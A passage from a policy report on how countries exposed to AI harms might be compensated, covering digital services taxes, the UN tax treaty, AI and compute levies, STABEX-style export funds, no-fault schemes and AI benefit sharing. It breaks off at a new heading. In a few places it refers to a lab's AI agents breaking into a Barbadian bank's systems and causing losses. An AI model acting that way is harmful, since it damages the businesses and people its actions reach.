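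It is uncertain whether Trump could lawfully carry out his June threat. In February the Supreme Court struck down the country-by-country tariffs he had imposed under an emergency law, and the 10 per cent tariff that replaced them could last only 150 days. But a threat can work even if it is never carried out. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, a day before the first payments were due, after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

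A small country could lose much more from a retaliatory US tariff than it gains from taxing foreign digital firms. Suppose it collects $12 million a year from the tax and sells $500 million worth of goods to the United States. If a 100 per cent tariff reduced those sales by a fifth, its exporters would lose $100 million in revenue. To risk that loss, its government would have to be very sure that the United States would not impose the tariff.

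### The OECD deal and the UN tax convention

Countries would be less exposed to retaliation if they agreed on common rules. More than 135 did so in 2021 through the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Part of the deal would have let countries tax some of the profits of very large companies that sell to their residents. It covered companies with more than €20 billion in revenue and profits above 10 per cent of revenue. For tax purposes, it divided a quarter of the profit above that 10 per cent among countries according to the companies' sales in each.

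If a company had €100 billion in revenue and €30 billion in profit, countries could together have taxed €5 billion of the profit. A country with 0.1 per cent of the company's sales could have taxed €5 million, which would have raised €1.5 million at a 30 per cent rate. Kenya's 3 per cent tax would raise €3 million from the same sales. Countries that joined would also have had to give up their digital services taxes, so the deal was not obviously a good one for Kenya. A lab that made no profit would have owed nothing under the deal.

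This part of the deal never came into force. The other part, a 15 per cent minimum tax on large companies' profits, took effect in many countries, but in January 2026 the participating governments agreed to exempt US-based groups from its main provisions. Developing countries had complained that the OECD process neglected their interests. *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (Bajpai, 2026) describes how Nigeria and the other African states then pushed for a treaty under the United Nations, where every country has a vote.

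Negotiators released a full draft of the treaty's protocol on cross-border services on 20 July 2026. According to EY's *UN releases draft Framework Convention on International Tax Cooperation* (2026), it would let a country tax "automated digital services", which a firm provides over the internet with minimal human involvement. The examples include cloud computing and search engines, and an AI model that answers a bank's customers would seem to fit the definition too. The draft also covers existing digital services taxes. It caps the tax rate but leaves the number blank, so nobody can yet say how much a country would collect.

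Governments disagree about whether to tax revenue or profit. The dispute matters for AI because a tax on profit would collect nothing from a lab that is losing money. At the August session, many OECD countries called taxes on revenue unacceptable, according to IISD's *Midpoint of the UN Tax Convention Negotiations* (2026). The draft lets a firm choose to pay tax on a "reasonable allocation" of its profits instead. Switzerland and France called this option unworkable, and Kenya called it open to abuse. Some European delegates also want each country to choose which provisions apply to its existing treaties. The chair of these talks said negotiators would decide by majority if they could not reach consensus.

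A sixth session opened in Nairobi on 30 November. The *NYU Project Hub on the UN Framework Convention on International Tax Cooperation* lists revised drafts of the main convention and of a protocol on tax disputes for that session, but none of the services protocol. Three more sessions will follow in 2027, and the final texts are due at the General Assembly that September.

The United States has walked out of the UN treaty talks and says it will reject the result. It was one of eight countries that voted against the terms for the negotiations, along with Australia, Britain, Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea. While it stays out, an exposed country that already has a tax treaty with it would still have to respect that treaty's limits on taxing American firms. The UN treaty could help when an American firm sells through a subsidiary in a country that has joined, such as Ireland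 if it signs. It might also give governments some protection from American retaliation, since a 100 per cent tariff on a hundred countries at once would be costly for the United States.

### Levies on AI use and computing power

Anthropic and OpenAI have both floated higher taxes on companies that benefit from AI, according to Human Rights Watch. In May 2025 Dario Amodei suggested a "token tax", under which perhaps 3 per cent of the revenue from each use of a model would go to the government. Tokens are short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and labs usually bill business customers by the number they use. A 3 per cent levy on Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 would have raised $510 million.

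A fixed charge per token would be a poor alternative while prices are changing. A levy of 10 cents per million tokens is 1 per cent of the price when a million tokens sell for $10, and 10 per cent when they sell for $1. Models also break up text in many less common languages into more tokens than the same text in English, so a Kenyan writing in Kikuyu could pay more than an American asking the same question. And no lab would count the tokens when someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer.

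A levy on computing power would reach those models too, at least while someone is training them. The government could charge data centres for each hour an AI chip runs, or take a percentage of chip sales. Large data centres and chip factories are hard to hide. NVIDIA had $215.9 billion in revenue in its 2026 financial year, so a 1 per cent levy on its sales would have raised about $2.2 billion, roughly 18 times what it would have owed under the windfall clause. The levy would also fall on chips used to forecast the weather or search for new drugs, and it would encourage companies to build data centres in countries that did not charge it.

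The country where the lab, data centre or chip company is based could collect either levy most easily. In most cases that is the United States or China, whose government would then decide how to spend the money. O'Keefe and colleagues likewise expect taxes on windfall profits to benefit mainly the citizens of the country that collects them. An exposed country would again depend on the developer country's willingness to share the money.

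The digital development tax has had an international purpose from the start. Guterres proposed that companies which have benefited from a free and open internet should help pay to connect people who are still offline and to make the digital world safer. The Global Digital Justice Forum took up the idea in an appeal to governments reviewing the UN's digital goals in 2025. It put the number of people offline at 2.6 billion, about a third of the world. The appeal does not set a rate or settle who would collect the tax. The Forum also asks governments to stop taxing people's use of social media and mobile money, because such taxes discourage the poorest from going online. A levy on AI use could also discourage people in poor countries from using AI if firms passed it on to them.

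### How the instruments compare

| Instrument | When money comes in | Who controls it | How firms can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | Only after a firm's profit passes 0.1% of gross world product, and mostly after 1% | The distributor named in the contract | Refuse to sign, spend the profit, or sell the AI early |
| Digital services tax | As soon as a firm has local sales | The country where the customers are | Under-report sales, pass on the cost, or get the US government to threaten tariffs |
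| OECD profit sharing | Never came into force; would need high profits | The countries where the customers are | Keep profits below 10% of revenue |
| Levy on AI use | As soon as people pay for AI | Most likely the developer country | Move abroad or release models that users run themselves |
| Levy on computing power | When companies buy or run AI chips, even before a model earns anything | The country with the chip companies or data centres | Build data centres where there is no levy |
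| Digital development tax | Undecided | Undecided, but intended for people who are offline | Depends on the design |

Suppose a lab has $68 billion in annual revenue, as Anthropic would after four quarters like its last one, and makes no profit. It would owe nothing under the windfall clause or the OECD deal. A 3 per cent levy on AI use would raise $2 billion, nearly all of which would probably go to the American government. An exposed country with 0.1 per cent of the lab's sales could raise about $2 million with a tax like Kenya's. That would pay for less than half of the hacked bank's repairs, but the country could collect it this year without anyone else's permission if it was willing to risk the tariff.

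If the same lab's profit later reached 2 per cent of gross world product, the windfall clause would bring in $264 billion, and a country with few AI customers could receive far more from it than from taxing its own sales. A lab that is losing money gives up nothing this year by signing. Exposed countries therefore have good reason to ask for a clause now, while they look elsewhere for money to cover losses that have already begun.

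## Paying countries for measured shortfalls without proof of fault

A fund can pay whenever a chosen measure, such as a country's export earnings, falls below a reference level, without anyone having to establish who caused the loss. The IMF began lending on a similar basis in 1963, and the European Community paid commodity exporters this way from 1975. Both schemes paid out billions before governments closed them. A fund that used the same method for service exports would help a country that suddenly lost a large share of them. But it would also pay for losses caused by ordinary recessions, and it could pay nothing for a slow decline.

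### STABEX and commodity exports

STABEX, from the French for stabilising export earnings, was part of the Lomé Convention between the European Community and African, Caribbean and Pacific countries. Hewitt (2007) recounts in *Compensatory Finance* that Claude Cheysson, the European commissioner for development, sold it to them as insurance for which Europe would pay the premium. Europe had its own reasons to be generous. Oil exporters had just quadrupled their prices, and STABEX helped to deflect demands for wider intervention in commodity markets. France also wanted something for its former colonies in return for the sugar deal Britain had obtained for some of its own.

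Under the rules of the 1990s, the reference level (R) for a product was a country's average export earnings from it over the previous six years, leaving out the best and the worst year. If actual earnings (E) fell short, the basic payment was:

R − E − 4.5% of R

For the least developed countries the deduction was 1 per cent. Suppose a country outside this group earned 80, 90, 100, 110, 120 and 150 million ecus (the European unit of account before the euro) from coffee in six successive years, then 70 million in the seventh. Averaging the first six years without the lowest and highest gives a reference level of 105 million. The shortfall was 35 million and the deduction 4.7 million, so the country could receive 30.3 million.

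Countries did not have to show why their export earnings had fallen, and a bad harvest qualified as well as a low price. The Commission could refuse or reduce a payment if the country had discriminated against the Community or held back its own supply. It took most export figures from the Community's import statistics, so a government could not get a payment by under-reporting its sales. A related scheme for minerals, Sysmin, also covered mines that became unviable because of major technological change.

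According to Griffith-Jones and Ocampo's *Compensatory Financing for Shocks*, STABEX made up 31 per cent of European aid under the third Lomé Convention and 18 per cent under the fourth. But its budget was fixed, and commodity prices often fall together. After prices slumped around 1980, it could pay only about half of the valid claims for 1980 and less than half for 1981.

Payments were also slow. A country had until 31 March to send its figures for the previous year, and the Commission had until 31 July to decide in straightforward cases. The country and the Commission then had to agree on how to spend the payment. Unless the Commission paid an advance, help for a price collapse in January could take 18 months or more to arrive, and by then the price might have recovered. Hewitt concludes that STABEX and the IMF's scheme both tended to add to booms and slumps instead of smoothing them.

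Economists disagree about how much STABEX helped. Aiello's *The Stabilisation of LDCs' Export Earnings* (1999) examined the payments one commodity at a time and found, contrary to earlier studies, that they helped the sectors that had lost earnings. It also found no conclusive evidence for the common view that late payments helped less.

STABEX covered no shortfalls after those of 1999, according to a European Commission report. Recipients had wanted to keep it, but it gave them money as an entitlement, and the European Union wanted aid to depend on performance, as *Allocation of EU Aid towards ACP-Countries* describes. Donors had also come to prefer paying directly into government budgets, and they no longer feared commodity cartels as they had in 1975.

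Its successor, FLEX, was harder to qualify for. A country's export revenue had to fall by 10 per cent (2 per cent for the poorest, landlocked and island countries), and its budget deficit had to worsen too. For 2003, 17 countries qualified. Thirteen of them received a total of €77 million, and the other four received nothing because they had used up their allocations. *Experiences with Traditional Compensatory Finance Schemes and Lessons from FLEX* found that payments came too slowly until a revision in 2008.

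### The IMF's loans for export shortfalls

The IMF's Compensatory Financing Facility lent money to countries whose export earnings had temporarily fallen for reasons beyond their control. From 1979 it also covered falls in tourism receipts and in money migrants sent home. By 2000 it had lent 25 billion special drawing rights, the IMF's unit of account, in response to 344 requests. It provided more than a quarter of all IMF credit between 1976 and 1985, according to *The Stabilizing Role of the Compensatory Financing Facility* (1988). Barbados borrowed from it in February 1992.

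The IMF compared a year's exports with a five-year average centred on that year, so it had to forecast exports for the next two years. A country could qualify if its exports had grown more slowly than usual, even if they had not fallen. Griffith-Jones and Ocampo prefer this to FLEX's rule, since slower growth can hurt an economy too. They report that the IMF's loans covered about half of developing countries' export shortfalls between 1976 and 1981.

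The IMF's Compensatory Financing Facility lent with few conditions for its first 20 years. From 1983 borrowers had to accept an IMF mission and the remedies it recommended, which delayed the money. The IMF tightened the conditions again in 2000, and no country borrowed after that. The attacks of 11 September 2001 left 19 countries, many of them in the Caribbean and the Middle East, with large losses of tourism revenue, but none used the facility, according to the IMF's *Review of the Compensatory Financing Facility* (2004). In March 2009 the IMF's directors agreed to abolish it.

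The IMF's staff argued that middle-income countries could now borrow elsewhere, and that nobody could reliably tell a temporary shock from a permanent one when it began. In research they cited, half of the countries typically recovered half of a loss in their terms of trade within four years, while a third showed no sign of recovering. Griffith-Jones and Ocampo would instead respond to this uncertainty by lending quickly whatever the cause and extending the repayment period if the loss lasted, with grants for low-income countries.

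A loan makes more sense when a country needs money before the evidence is available. But it is a poor remedy for a country whose export industry AI has permanently replaced, because the country would have to repay the loan from smaller export earnings.

### Disaster cover in the Caribbean

Parametric disaster cover can pay much faster. Caribbean governments pay premiums to a shared insurer, CCRIF, which uses a storm's strength and a computer model to estimate a country's losses. CCRIF can then pay without anyone inspecting the damage first (Bolivar, 2025, *CCRIF SPC to disburse US$70.8 million to Jamaica following Hurricane Melissa*).

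Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica on 28 October 2025. Three days later, CCRIF announced a payment of $70.8 million for the storm, and on 6 November it added $21.1 million for the rain. Jamaica had received the first $8 million by 3 November (CCRIF 2025). A separate catastrophe bond, under which investors lose their money if a storm is bad enough, paid out its full $150 million based on the storm's path and central air pressure (World Bank 2025). By contrast, *L&D Pilot Funding Arrangements* (Müller and Bakhtaoui 2023) notes that international climate funds can take months or years to decide on a project.

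The three payments to Jamaica came to $241.9 million, less than 3 per cent of the physical damage, which the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank estimated at $8.8 billion. The cover still provided what its buyers expected, which was cash while they arranged larger sums.

The measure can also differ from the true loss, which insurers call basis risk. A country can suffer serious damage from a storm that falls just short of the trigger, or collect a large payment for one that mostly hits empty land. When Hurricane Beryl hit Jamaica in July 2024, the catastrophe bond paid nothing because the air pressure did not fall low enough. CCRIF paid $26.6 million for the same storm, according to The Royal Gazette.

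### Schemes that pay people

Payments to governments may never reach the people who lost money. A no-fault scheme can pay those people directly, although they usually still have to show what caused their loss.

COVAX, which supplied COVID-19 vaccines to poorer countries, set up a no-fault compensation scheme in 2021 for people in 92 countries and territories. Claimants needed medical evidence, and reviewers had to find that the vaccine had probably caused a serious injury, but claimants did not have to show that the manufacturer had been careless. The payment was 12 times the country's GDP per person, adjusted for the severity of the injury. A levy of 10 cents a dose helped fund the scheme, and anyone who accepted a payment gave up the right to sue. Tran points out that the scheme could reach people in conflict zones and in countries with weak courts, and that it let manufacturers supply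 vaccines without first working out their liability in every country.

The United States created Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962 for workers who lose their jobs to foreign competition. The Labor Department decided whether imports or a move abroad had "contributed importantly" to the layoffs at a workplace. The law defined this as a cause that was important but not necessarily more important than any other. Workers who qualified could receive retraining and extended income support. The programme stopped accepting new groups of workers in July 2022, when Congress let its authority lapse.

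Evaluations of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) have produced conflicting results. *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program Under the 2002 Amendments* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012) compared participants with similar unemployed workers from the same areas and found that participants earned about $3,300 less in the fourth year after losing their jobs. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) used the fact that some government investigators approved more applications than others, which made approval partly a matter of luck. Approved workers gave up about $10,000 in income while they trained, but over ten years they earned about $50,000 more in total than they otherwise would have, although the annual gain had disappeared by the end of that period.

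Hyman's design is the more convincing of the two. Workers whose whole industry is shrinking may have worse prospects than other unemployed people with similar recorded characteristics, and matching cannot fully correct for that. The fading gain still suggests that a single course of training is not a lasting remedy.

The programme also offered wage insurance to workers aged 50 and over who took a lower-paid job. It paid half the difference between their old and new wages, and in later years it capped the total at $10,000 over two years. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, compared workers just above and below the age limit. Those who qualified returned to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years. The same rule would pay $3,000 a year to a Bridgetown call centre agent whose wage fell from $16,000 a year to $10,000.

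The European Union's Globalisation Adjustment Fund, which began in 2007, pays part of the cost when a member state retrains workers after a mass layoff. Since 2021 it has covered large restructurings whatever their cause, including automation, normally if at least 200 people lose their jobs. About half of the workers it helped in its first years found new work, but without a comparison group this doesn't show what the fund achieved. The European Court of Auditors found in 2013 that about a third of the money went to income support that member states would have paid anyway.

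Both programmes help only workers at home. The staff of a Barbadian call centre could not apply to either, even if an American AI service had clearly replaced them. An international fund could pay for a similar programme in Barbados, and the American test of cause would be much easier to meet than the one in international law.

### An illustrative fund for service exports

Suppose a fund pays half of any fall in service-export earnings beyond 10 per cent of the previous five-year average. If A is that average and E is this year's earnings, the fund pays:

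½ × (0.9 × A − E)

The fund pays nothing if a country's export earnings (E) are above 90 per cent of their multi-year average (A). The invented country from the earlier calculation earns $8 billion a year from service exports and loses 30 per cent of that to AI, which leaves $5.6 billion. Payments start below $7.2 billion, so the fund pays half of the $1.6 billion gap, or $800 million. If the exports never recover, the payments shrink as the bad years lower the average.

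| Year after the fall | Previous five-year average | Payments start below | Earnings | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $8.00bn | $7.20bn | $5.60bn | $0.80bn |
| 2 | $7.52bn | $6.77bn | $5.60bn | $0.58bn |
| 3 | $7.04bn | $6.34bn | $5.60bn | $0.37bn |
| 4 | $6.56bn | $5.90bn | $5.60bn | $0.15bn |
| 5 | $6.08bn | $5.47bn | $5.60bn | $0 |

Over five years, the country loses $12 billion in exports and receives $1.9 billion. That could be reasonable if the purpose is to give people time to find other work. But an industry that shrinks by 3 per cent a year would never trigger a payment, even though its exports would be 26 per cent lower after ten years. A fixed reference level would solve this problem, but it would mean paying for decades for an industry that might have declined anyway.

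A recession could trigger the same payment even if AI played no part. If foreign clients cut their spending and earnings fell to $5.6 billion for one year, the country would still receive $800 million. To correct for this, the fund could deduct the average fall in service exports worldwide. If that fall were 10 per cent, the fund would subtract $800 million from the $1.6 billion gap and pay $400 million. But if AI was reducing service exports everywhere, the deduction would also remove some of the losses the fund was meant to cover.

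Currency movements can also distort payments. Suppose all the clients pay in euros and the fund measures earnings in dollars. If the euro falls by 20 per cent against the dollar, earnings drop to $6.4 billion and the fund pays $400 million, although no client has left. Measuring in local currency could be worse. Suppose the clients pay in dollars, earnings fall from $8 billion to $5.6 billion, and the exchange rate goes from 50 pesos per dollar to 70. In pesos, earnings fall only from 400 billion to 392 billion, so the fund pays nothing. A country's currency often weakens when it loses a major export, so a local-currency measure could fail when the country most needs compensation.

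The fund would also fail to cover the loss if the country's own firms kept their clients but replaced their staff with AI. The industry's payroll could fall from $5 billion to $2.5 billion while exports stayed at $8 billion. Applying the same formula to payroll would produce a $1 billion payment, but the payroll figures would come from the country asking for the money. STABEX could check coffee sales against European import records. Services do not pass through customs, and importers' figures for them often disagree with exporters'.

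A fund would have to prepare for many claims at once. A hurricane usually hits a few islands, but a single new AI model could take work from every outsourcing country in the same year. Four countries like the one in the example would claim $3.2 billion in the first year, more than the $3 billion Guterres wants for AI capacity. The fund would need large reserves or a rule like STABEX's for reducing every payment when money ran short.

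### Matching the payment to the AI harm

This method best suits a sudden collapse in service exports, because those exports are measured regularly and the country needs money before anyone can prove the cause. It could also suit a cyberattack that stopped a country's whole payment system. A fund might pay a set amount for every hour of the outage after the first 12, whether or not investigators had found the attacker. The fund would have to exclude power cuts and ordinary software failures, or accept that it would sometimes pay for those too.

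Payments based on national statistics would not suit the hacked bank in Bridgetown, because its loss would barely register in them. It has a $4 million repair bill that an assessor can check instead. People injured by bad medical advice from an AI system would be better served by a scheme like the vaccine programme, in which reviewers look at each case, with a small charge on AI use to pay for it. The reviewers would need to see what the system had told the patient, so the lab or the patient would have to keep a record of the conversation.

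Election misinformation fits neither approach. A fund could measure trust in elections by survey, but trust also falls after a corruption scandal or a bitter campaign, and the government that caused the fall could then collect the money.

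## Sharing AI access, computing power and money

Many proposals for helping exposed countries would give them a share of AI's benefits rather than pay them damages. Under these proposals, nobody has to prove a loss or admit causing one. Many governments also want AI at least as much as compensation for its harms.

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, identifies three main motives behind proposals to share AI's benefits. Supporters want poorer countries to grow faster, to depend less on foreign technology, or to cooperate with the countries that share. The last motive can be selfish, since the United States or China may share AI to win allies and find customers for its firms. A government gains much less from paying damages, which probably helps explain why countries that develop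 AI prefer to talk about sharing. But a donor that wants customers will offer discounts on its own products before it helps other countries build competing ones.

Dennis and colleagues divide the options into sharing the resources to build AI, sharing access to finished systems, and sharing the money that AI earns.

### Resources for building AI

A donor can provide computing power, training data, technical know-how or courses for engineers. Computing power is among the most expensive of these. OpenAI used an estimated $78 million of computing power to train GPT-4, and Google used $191 million to train Gemini Ultra. Both models are now old. A donor could buy chips for a country or pay for time on chips in somebody else's data centre. Several countries could also share a pool of chips, as participants in Bridgetown proposed.

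Whoever runs a shared pool of AI access, computing power or money decides who may use it and for what. The US government also restricts exports of advanced chips, so a country that can afford them might still need US permission to buy them.

Chips are of little use without steady electricity, good data and people who can work with them. A country that trains engineers also has to give them a reason to stay. In 2022 only about a fifth of the AI researchers who had trained in India remained there, according to Dennis and colleagues.

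Sharing chips creates a security risk because chips that can adapt a health chatbot to a local language can also help somebody develop malware or a biological weapon. A company that rents out computing power can look for signs that a customer is training a dangerous model and cut that customer off. It can't do this with chips that a country owns. Providing rented computing power instead of chips is therefore safer for everyone else, but it leaves the recipient less independent.

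Sharing could also encourage a country slightly behind in AI to join a race it would otherwise have stayed out of, and to skip safety tests. This is a reason for caution about sharing with countries near the frontier, but hardly with those far behind it, such as Barbados.

### Access to AI systems

Labs can also let people in poorer countries use their systems cheaply or for free. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere. Average income in low-income countries was at most $1,145 a year, so a year's subscription cost at least 21 per cent of that. The price would have to fall below 30 cents a month to take the same share of income as in the United States, where the average is about $80,000.

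A lab would probably lose money on many customers at that price. It could charge people in rich countries more to make up for it, and Netflix already varies its prices by country. But some customers in rich countries would disguise their location to get the lower price.

Governments can pay for access instead. Between January 2020 and September 2023, the Export-Import Bank of the United States authorised nearly $8 million in financing to help other countries buy American AI. This financing is small and is meant to promote American exports as well as to help the buyers.

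The lab normally decides where to offer its system. In January 2025 OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in seven UN member states, including Syria and Venezuela. Users also need a suitable device, an internet connection and a model that works in their language. Only 37 per cent of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023, so most people there could not have used a free subscription.

When people use a model over the internet, its developer can watch for misuse and withdraw the service. Open-weight models are cheaper to obtain and leave the recipient less dependent on the developer, because nobody can switch off a downloaded copy. This also means that nobody can recall the model if it turns out to be dangerous.

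### A share of the profits

Money is more flexible than chips or subscriptions because a country can spend it on hiring nurses if it needs them more than AI. Companies could give away part of their profits, as they would under a windfall clause, or governments could tax the companies and increase foreign aid. Domestic politics makes the second option difficult. In 2023, only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's target of giving 0.7 per cent of national income in aid.

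Dennis and colleagues also discuss a public fund that would buy shares in AI companies and pay the dividends to countries. The shares would gain value as the companies prospered, which might be when AI was displacing the most workers. But a company that spends all its income on its next model pays no dividends, so the fund might have to sell shares to have anything to distribute.

A company, a national treasury or a fund's board would decide how to divide the money between countries, and someone would then have to decide who gets it within each country. Paying individuals directly avoids corrupt officials, but a government could fairly object if foreigners decided how to spend very large sums on its territory. Of the three approaches, sharing money does the least to spread dangerous AI capabilities, though a government could still use the money to buy a surveillance system.

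### Safety conditions on access

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, December 2025), published by an AI governance group at Oxford, includes safety in its definition of benefit sharing. The framework's three pillars are redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and preventing dangerous capabilities from spreading. Dennis and colleagues also want safeguards, but they treat danger as a possible downside of sharing, whereas Adan and colleagues make preventing it one of the aims.

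Under such a framework, a country might receive a model that reads X-rays but not one that excels at finding software flaws. This restriction could protect exposed countries, which have few people to deal with an attack. But defenders need some of the same skills as attackers. When Hugging Face sought help with the break-in, commercial models' safeguards blocked its requests. A Barbadian response team would have the same problem, so it would be better to give approved defenders access to the restricted models than to withhold those models from everyone.

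Conditions are easier to justify for a gift than for a debt. A lab that donates computing power can reasonably require the recipient to guard it, and a developer country might offer to share AI in return for a safety agreement. But a lab that owes the hacked bank $4 million should not be able to withhold the money until Barbados adopts the lab's security rules, or pay the bank in AI subscriptions instead of cash.

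### The UN's proposed Global Fund for AI

In September 2024, the UN's advisory body on AI recommended a global fund to "put a floor under the AI divide". It wanted countries in every region to have at least enough skills and computing power to adapt models to their own needs. Governments then asked Secretary-General António Guterres for voluntary ways to pay for this, and he set them out in the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025).

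The fund would begin with $1 billion to $3 billion and spend two to four years helping countries that have almost no AI capacity. A committee of donors, UN bodies and representatives of the recipients would guide it, with advice from independent experts. The fund could close once it had met its goals.

Most of the first recipients would probably be among the 92 countries classed as least developed, landlocked developing or small island states. If those 92 shared $3 billion equally, each would get about $33 million, less than half the cost of the computing power for GPT-4. The Philippines belongs to none of these groups, so it would probably have to wait despite its 1.9 million outsourcing jobs. The fund would choose countries by how little AI capacity they have, which is a poor guide to how much AI has harmed them.

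Governments and charities would provide most of the money. Guterres also suggested that large technology platforms donate 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the value of their transactions. To raise $3 billion in a year, the platforms would have to handle $6 trillion in transactions at the higher rate or $30 trillion at the lower one. He pointed to a charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006 for Unitaid, a global health agency. But that is only about $130 million a year, and countries such as France require airlines to collect the charge.

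Another option is to borrow against donors' promises, as the vaccine alliance Gavi has done. If governments made binding pledges of $100 million a year for 20 years, the fund could raise about $1.4 billion immediately at an interest rate of 4 per cent. The later payments would go to investors, leaving the fund with less money in the 2040s. Creditor countries could also cancel a poor country's debts if it invested the same amount in AI.

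Guterres also suggested paying countries as they meet agreed targets. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria works this way and has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002. Tying payments to targets makes sense for a training programme, but a country owed compensation should not have to meet targets to receive it.

In New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres set the fund's target at $3 billion (*Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*). In July, he promised to send the General Assembly his recommendations for the fund "shortly" and called public investment in developing countries' AI capacity "a rounding error" next to the nearly half a trillion dollars that private investors had put into AI infrastructure the year before (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). The fund was still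 a proposal on 23 November, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so raising the money will fall largely to his successor.

The United States may not help. In September, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that talks on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

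Regional plans have larger targets. An African summit resolved in 2025 to create a $60 billion AI fund. The African Development Bank and the UN's development agency launched a separate AI 10 Billion Initiative in February 2026, and in October they were still working to put it into practice, according to UNDP (2026). Guterres warned in his 2025 report that several announcements of this kind had no identified source of funding.

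### What vaccine makers give in return for flu samples

The World Health Organization (WHO) already runs a scheme in which companies pay for something that countries share. Countries send the WHO's laboratory network samples of flu viruses that could cause a pandemic, and companies use them to make vaccines. In early 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of bird flu after an Australian company used one to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might not have been able to afford. Governments settled the dispute in 2011 with the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework.

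Under the framework, companies that use the network pay half of its running costs. Those costs were about $56.5 million a year when governments agreed on the rule, so the companies' share is about $28 million. WHO uses most of this money to prepare countries for a pandemic and keeps the rest for emergencies.

A vaccine maker that receives samples signs a contract with WHO and chooses at least two commitments from a list. For example, it can donate 10 per cent of the vaccine it produces during a pandemic and reserve another 10 per cent for WHO to buy at an affordable price. The percentages can vary between 5 and 20. By the end of the 2010s, the contracts covered roughly 400 million doses.

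The cash payments are small. At $28 million a year, raising the $3 billion that Guterres wants for AI would take 107 years. The reserved vaccines could be worth much more, if they arrive. During the 2009 flu pandemic, before the framework existed, Australia had its main vaccine maker supply Australians before filling an American order. Another government could do the same, regardless of what a company had promised WHO.

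AI labs could similarly promise to reserve computing power for security teams in exposed countries during a major cyberattack, and to give them models that will help investigate it. This might get the Barbadian bank's payments working again in one day instead of three, although the bank would still have to pay for its repairs.

Exposed countries have less to bargain with than Indonesia had. Vaccine makers needed its samples, but AI labs have already trained their models on much of what people in exposed countries have put online. These countries still control some data that labs may want, such as health records and new recordings of less common languages. Dennis and colleagues describe data trusts that would license this data to developers for a share of the revenue. A trust's income would depend on how useful its data was, so a country that had lost many jobs to AI could receive very little.

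### Whether access can replace a lost industry

The Philippines already has access to cheap AI and could lose many service jobs to it. Outsourcing contributes 8.2 per cent of the country's GDP. If AI replaced a tenth of that industry, the country would lose about 0.8 per cent of GDP, or roughly $4 billion a year, and 190,000 jobs, before anyone found other work.

The rest of the economy would have to produce only about 0.9 per cent more to make up for this. In the World Bank's most optimistic scenario, AI adds 0.8 percentage points a year to potential growth in emerging and developing economies. At that rate, a little over a year of extra growth would cover the loss. If half the industry disappeared, covering the loss would take between five and six years.

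But much of that growth would happen without benefit sharing, because Filipinos can already use ChatGPT. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that sharing may be redundant if AI spreads quickly through ordinary markets. A lab that offers access in place of compensation should get credit only for the difference its offer makes. If it cut the price of a subscription from $20 a month to $5, each subscriber would gain at most $180 a year. Ignoring any benefit to other people, the discount would need to reach more than 22 million subscribers to be worth $4 billion, in a country of about 115 million people.

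The Philippine government could tax the people who gained from AI and pay those who lost their jobs. But if it collected 15 per cent of the extra output in tax, it could replace only 15 per cent of the lost income.

A free subscription would not help the former call centre staff much either, because the client in Chicago has the same AI and no longer needs them to answer its calls. Some of them could find work helping local shops and clinics use AI, but those customers pay in pesos, and the country needs dollars from foreign clients to pay for imports.

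Access to AI could eventually restore the country's total income but still leave many of these workers poorer. Sharing money is the only one of the three approaches that could directly replace their wages, provided the money reached them.

### Using AI or owning the machines

Some advocates of AI for development want poor countries to spend their money on using AI and leave data centres and frontier models to others. Some evidence supports them. According to UNIN, the UN's scientific panel found in November 2026 that building frontier models is not the only way to benefit from AI, and that applications for specific tasks have already produced documented benefits in health and agriculture. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told the Bridgetown summit that AI needed to spread faster, especially in the Global South. Microsoft would profit if it did, though he may still be right.

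An equal share of the UN's proposed fund would be $33 million, enough to pay for about 137,000 subscriptions for a year at $20 a month. If each AI chip cost $50,000, including its share of the building and cooling, the same money would buy 660 chips, far too few to train a frontier model. The chips might also be out of date within five years. Starting a chip industry would be harder still, and Dennis and colleagues think most developing countries would have a better chance of assembling chips or running data centres.

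Mottley wants every country to be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, Xinhua reported. The co-chairs of the UN's Global Dialogue also stressed the need to move beyond access and build the capacity to develop, shape and govern AI, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. A country that only subscribes to foreign AI has little protection if the supplier raises prices or is ordered by its home government to cut off the service.

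In his 2025 report, Guterres suggested that the countries with the least capacity compromise by owning a small amount of computing power and renting the rest. A country could then keep sensitive records at home, test foreign models in its own languages and adapt an open-weight model for its schools. This is probably the best choice for most exposed countries, since it gives them some independence at a price they might be able to afford.

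None of these choices would restore the lost call-centre jobs. A data centre rarely employs more than a few hundred people once it is built. Adopting AI quickly could even eliminate more jobs at first, as local banks and government offices replace their own clerks. A country that follows the advice to adopt AI may therefore need more money for displaced workers than one that waits.

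## How payments would change the behaviour of developers and recipients

Making a lab pay for damage abroad can prevent some of that damage, but only if the payment rises with the harm or risk the lab creates. If a lab gives away a fixed share of its profit regardless of what its AI agents do, the payment gives it no extra reason to keep them out of a Barbadian bank's computer systems. Payments can also change how recipients behave, sometimes for the worse.

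### When a payment makes a developer more careful

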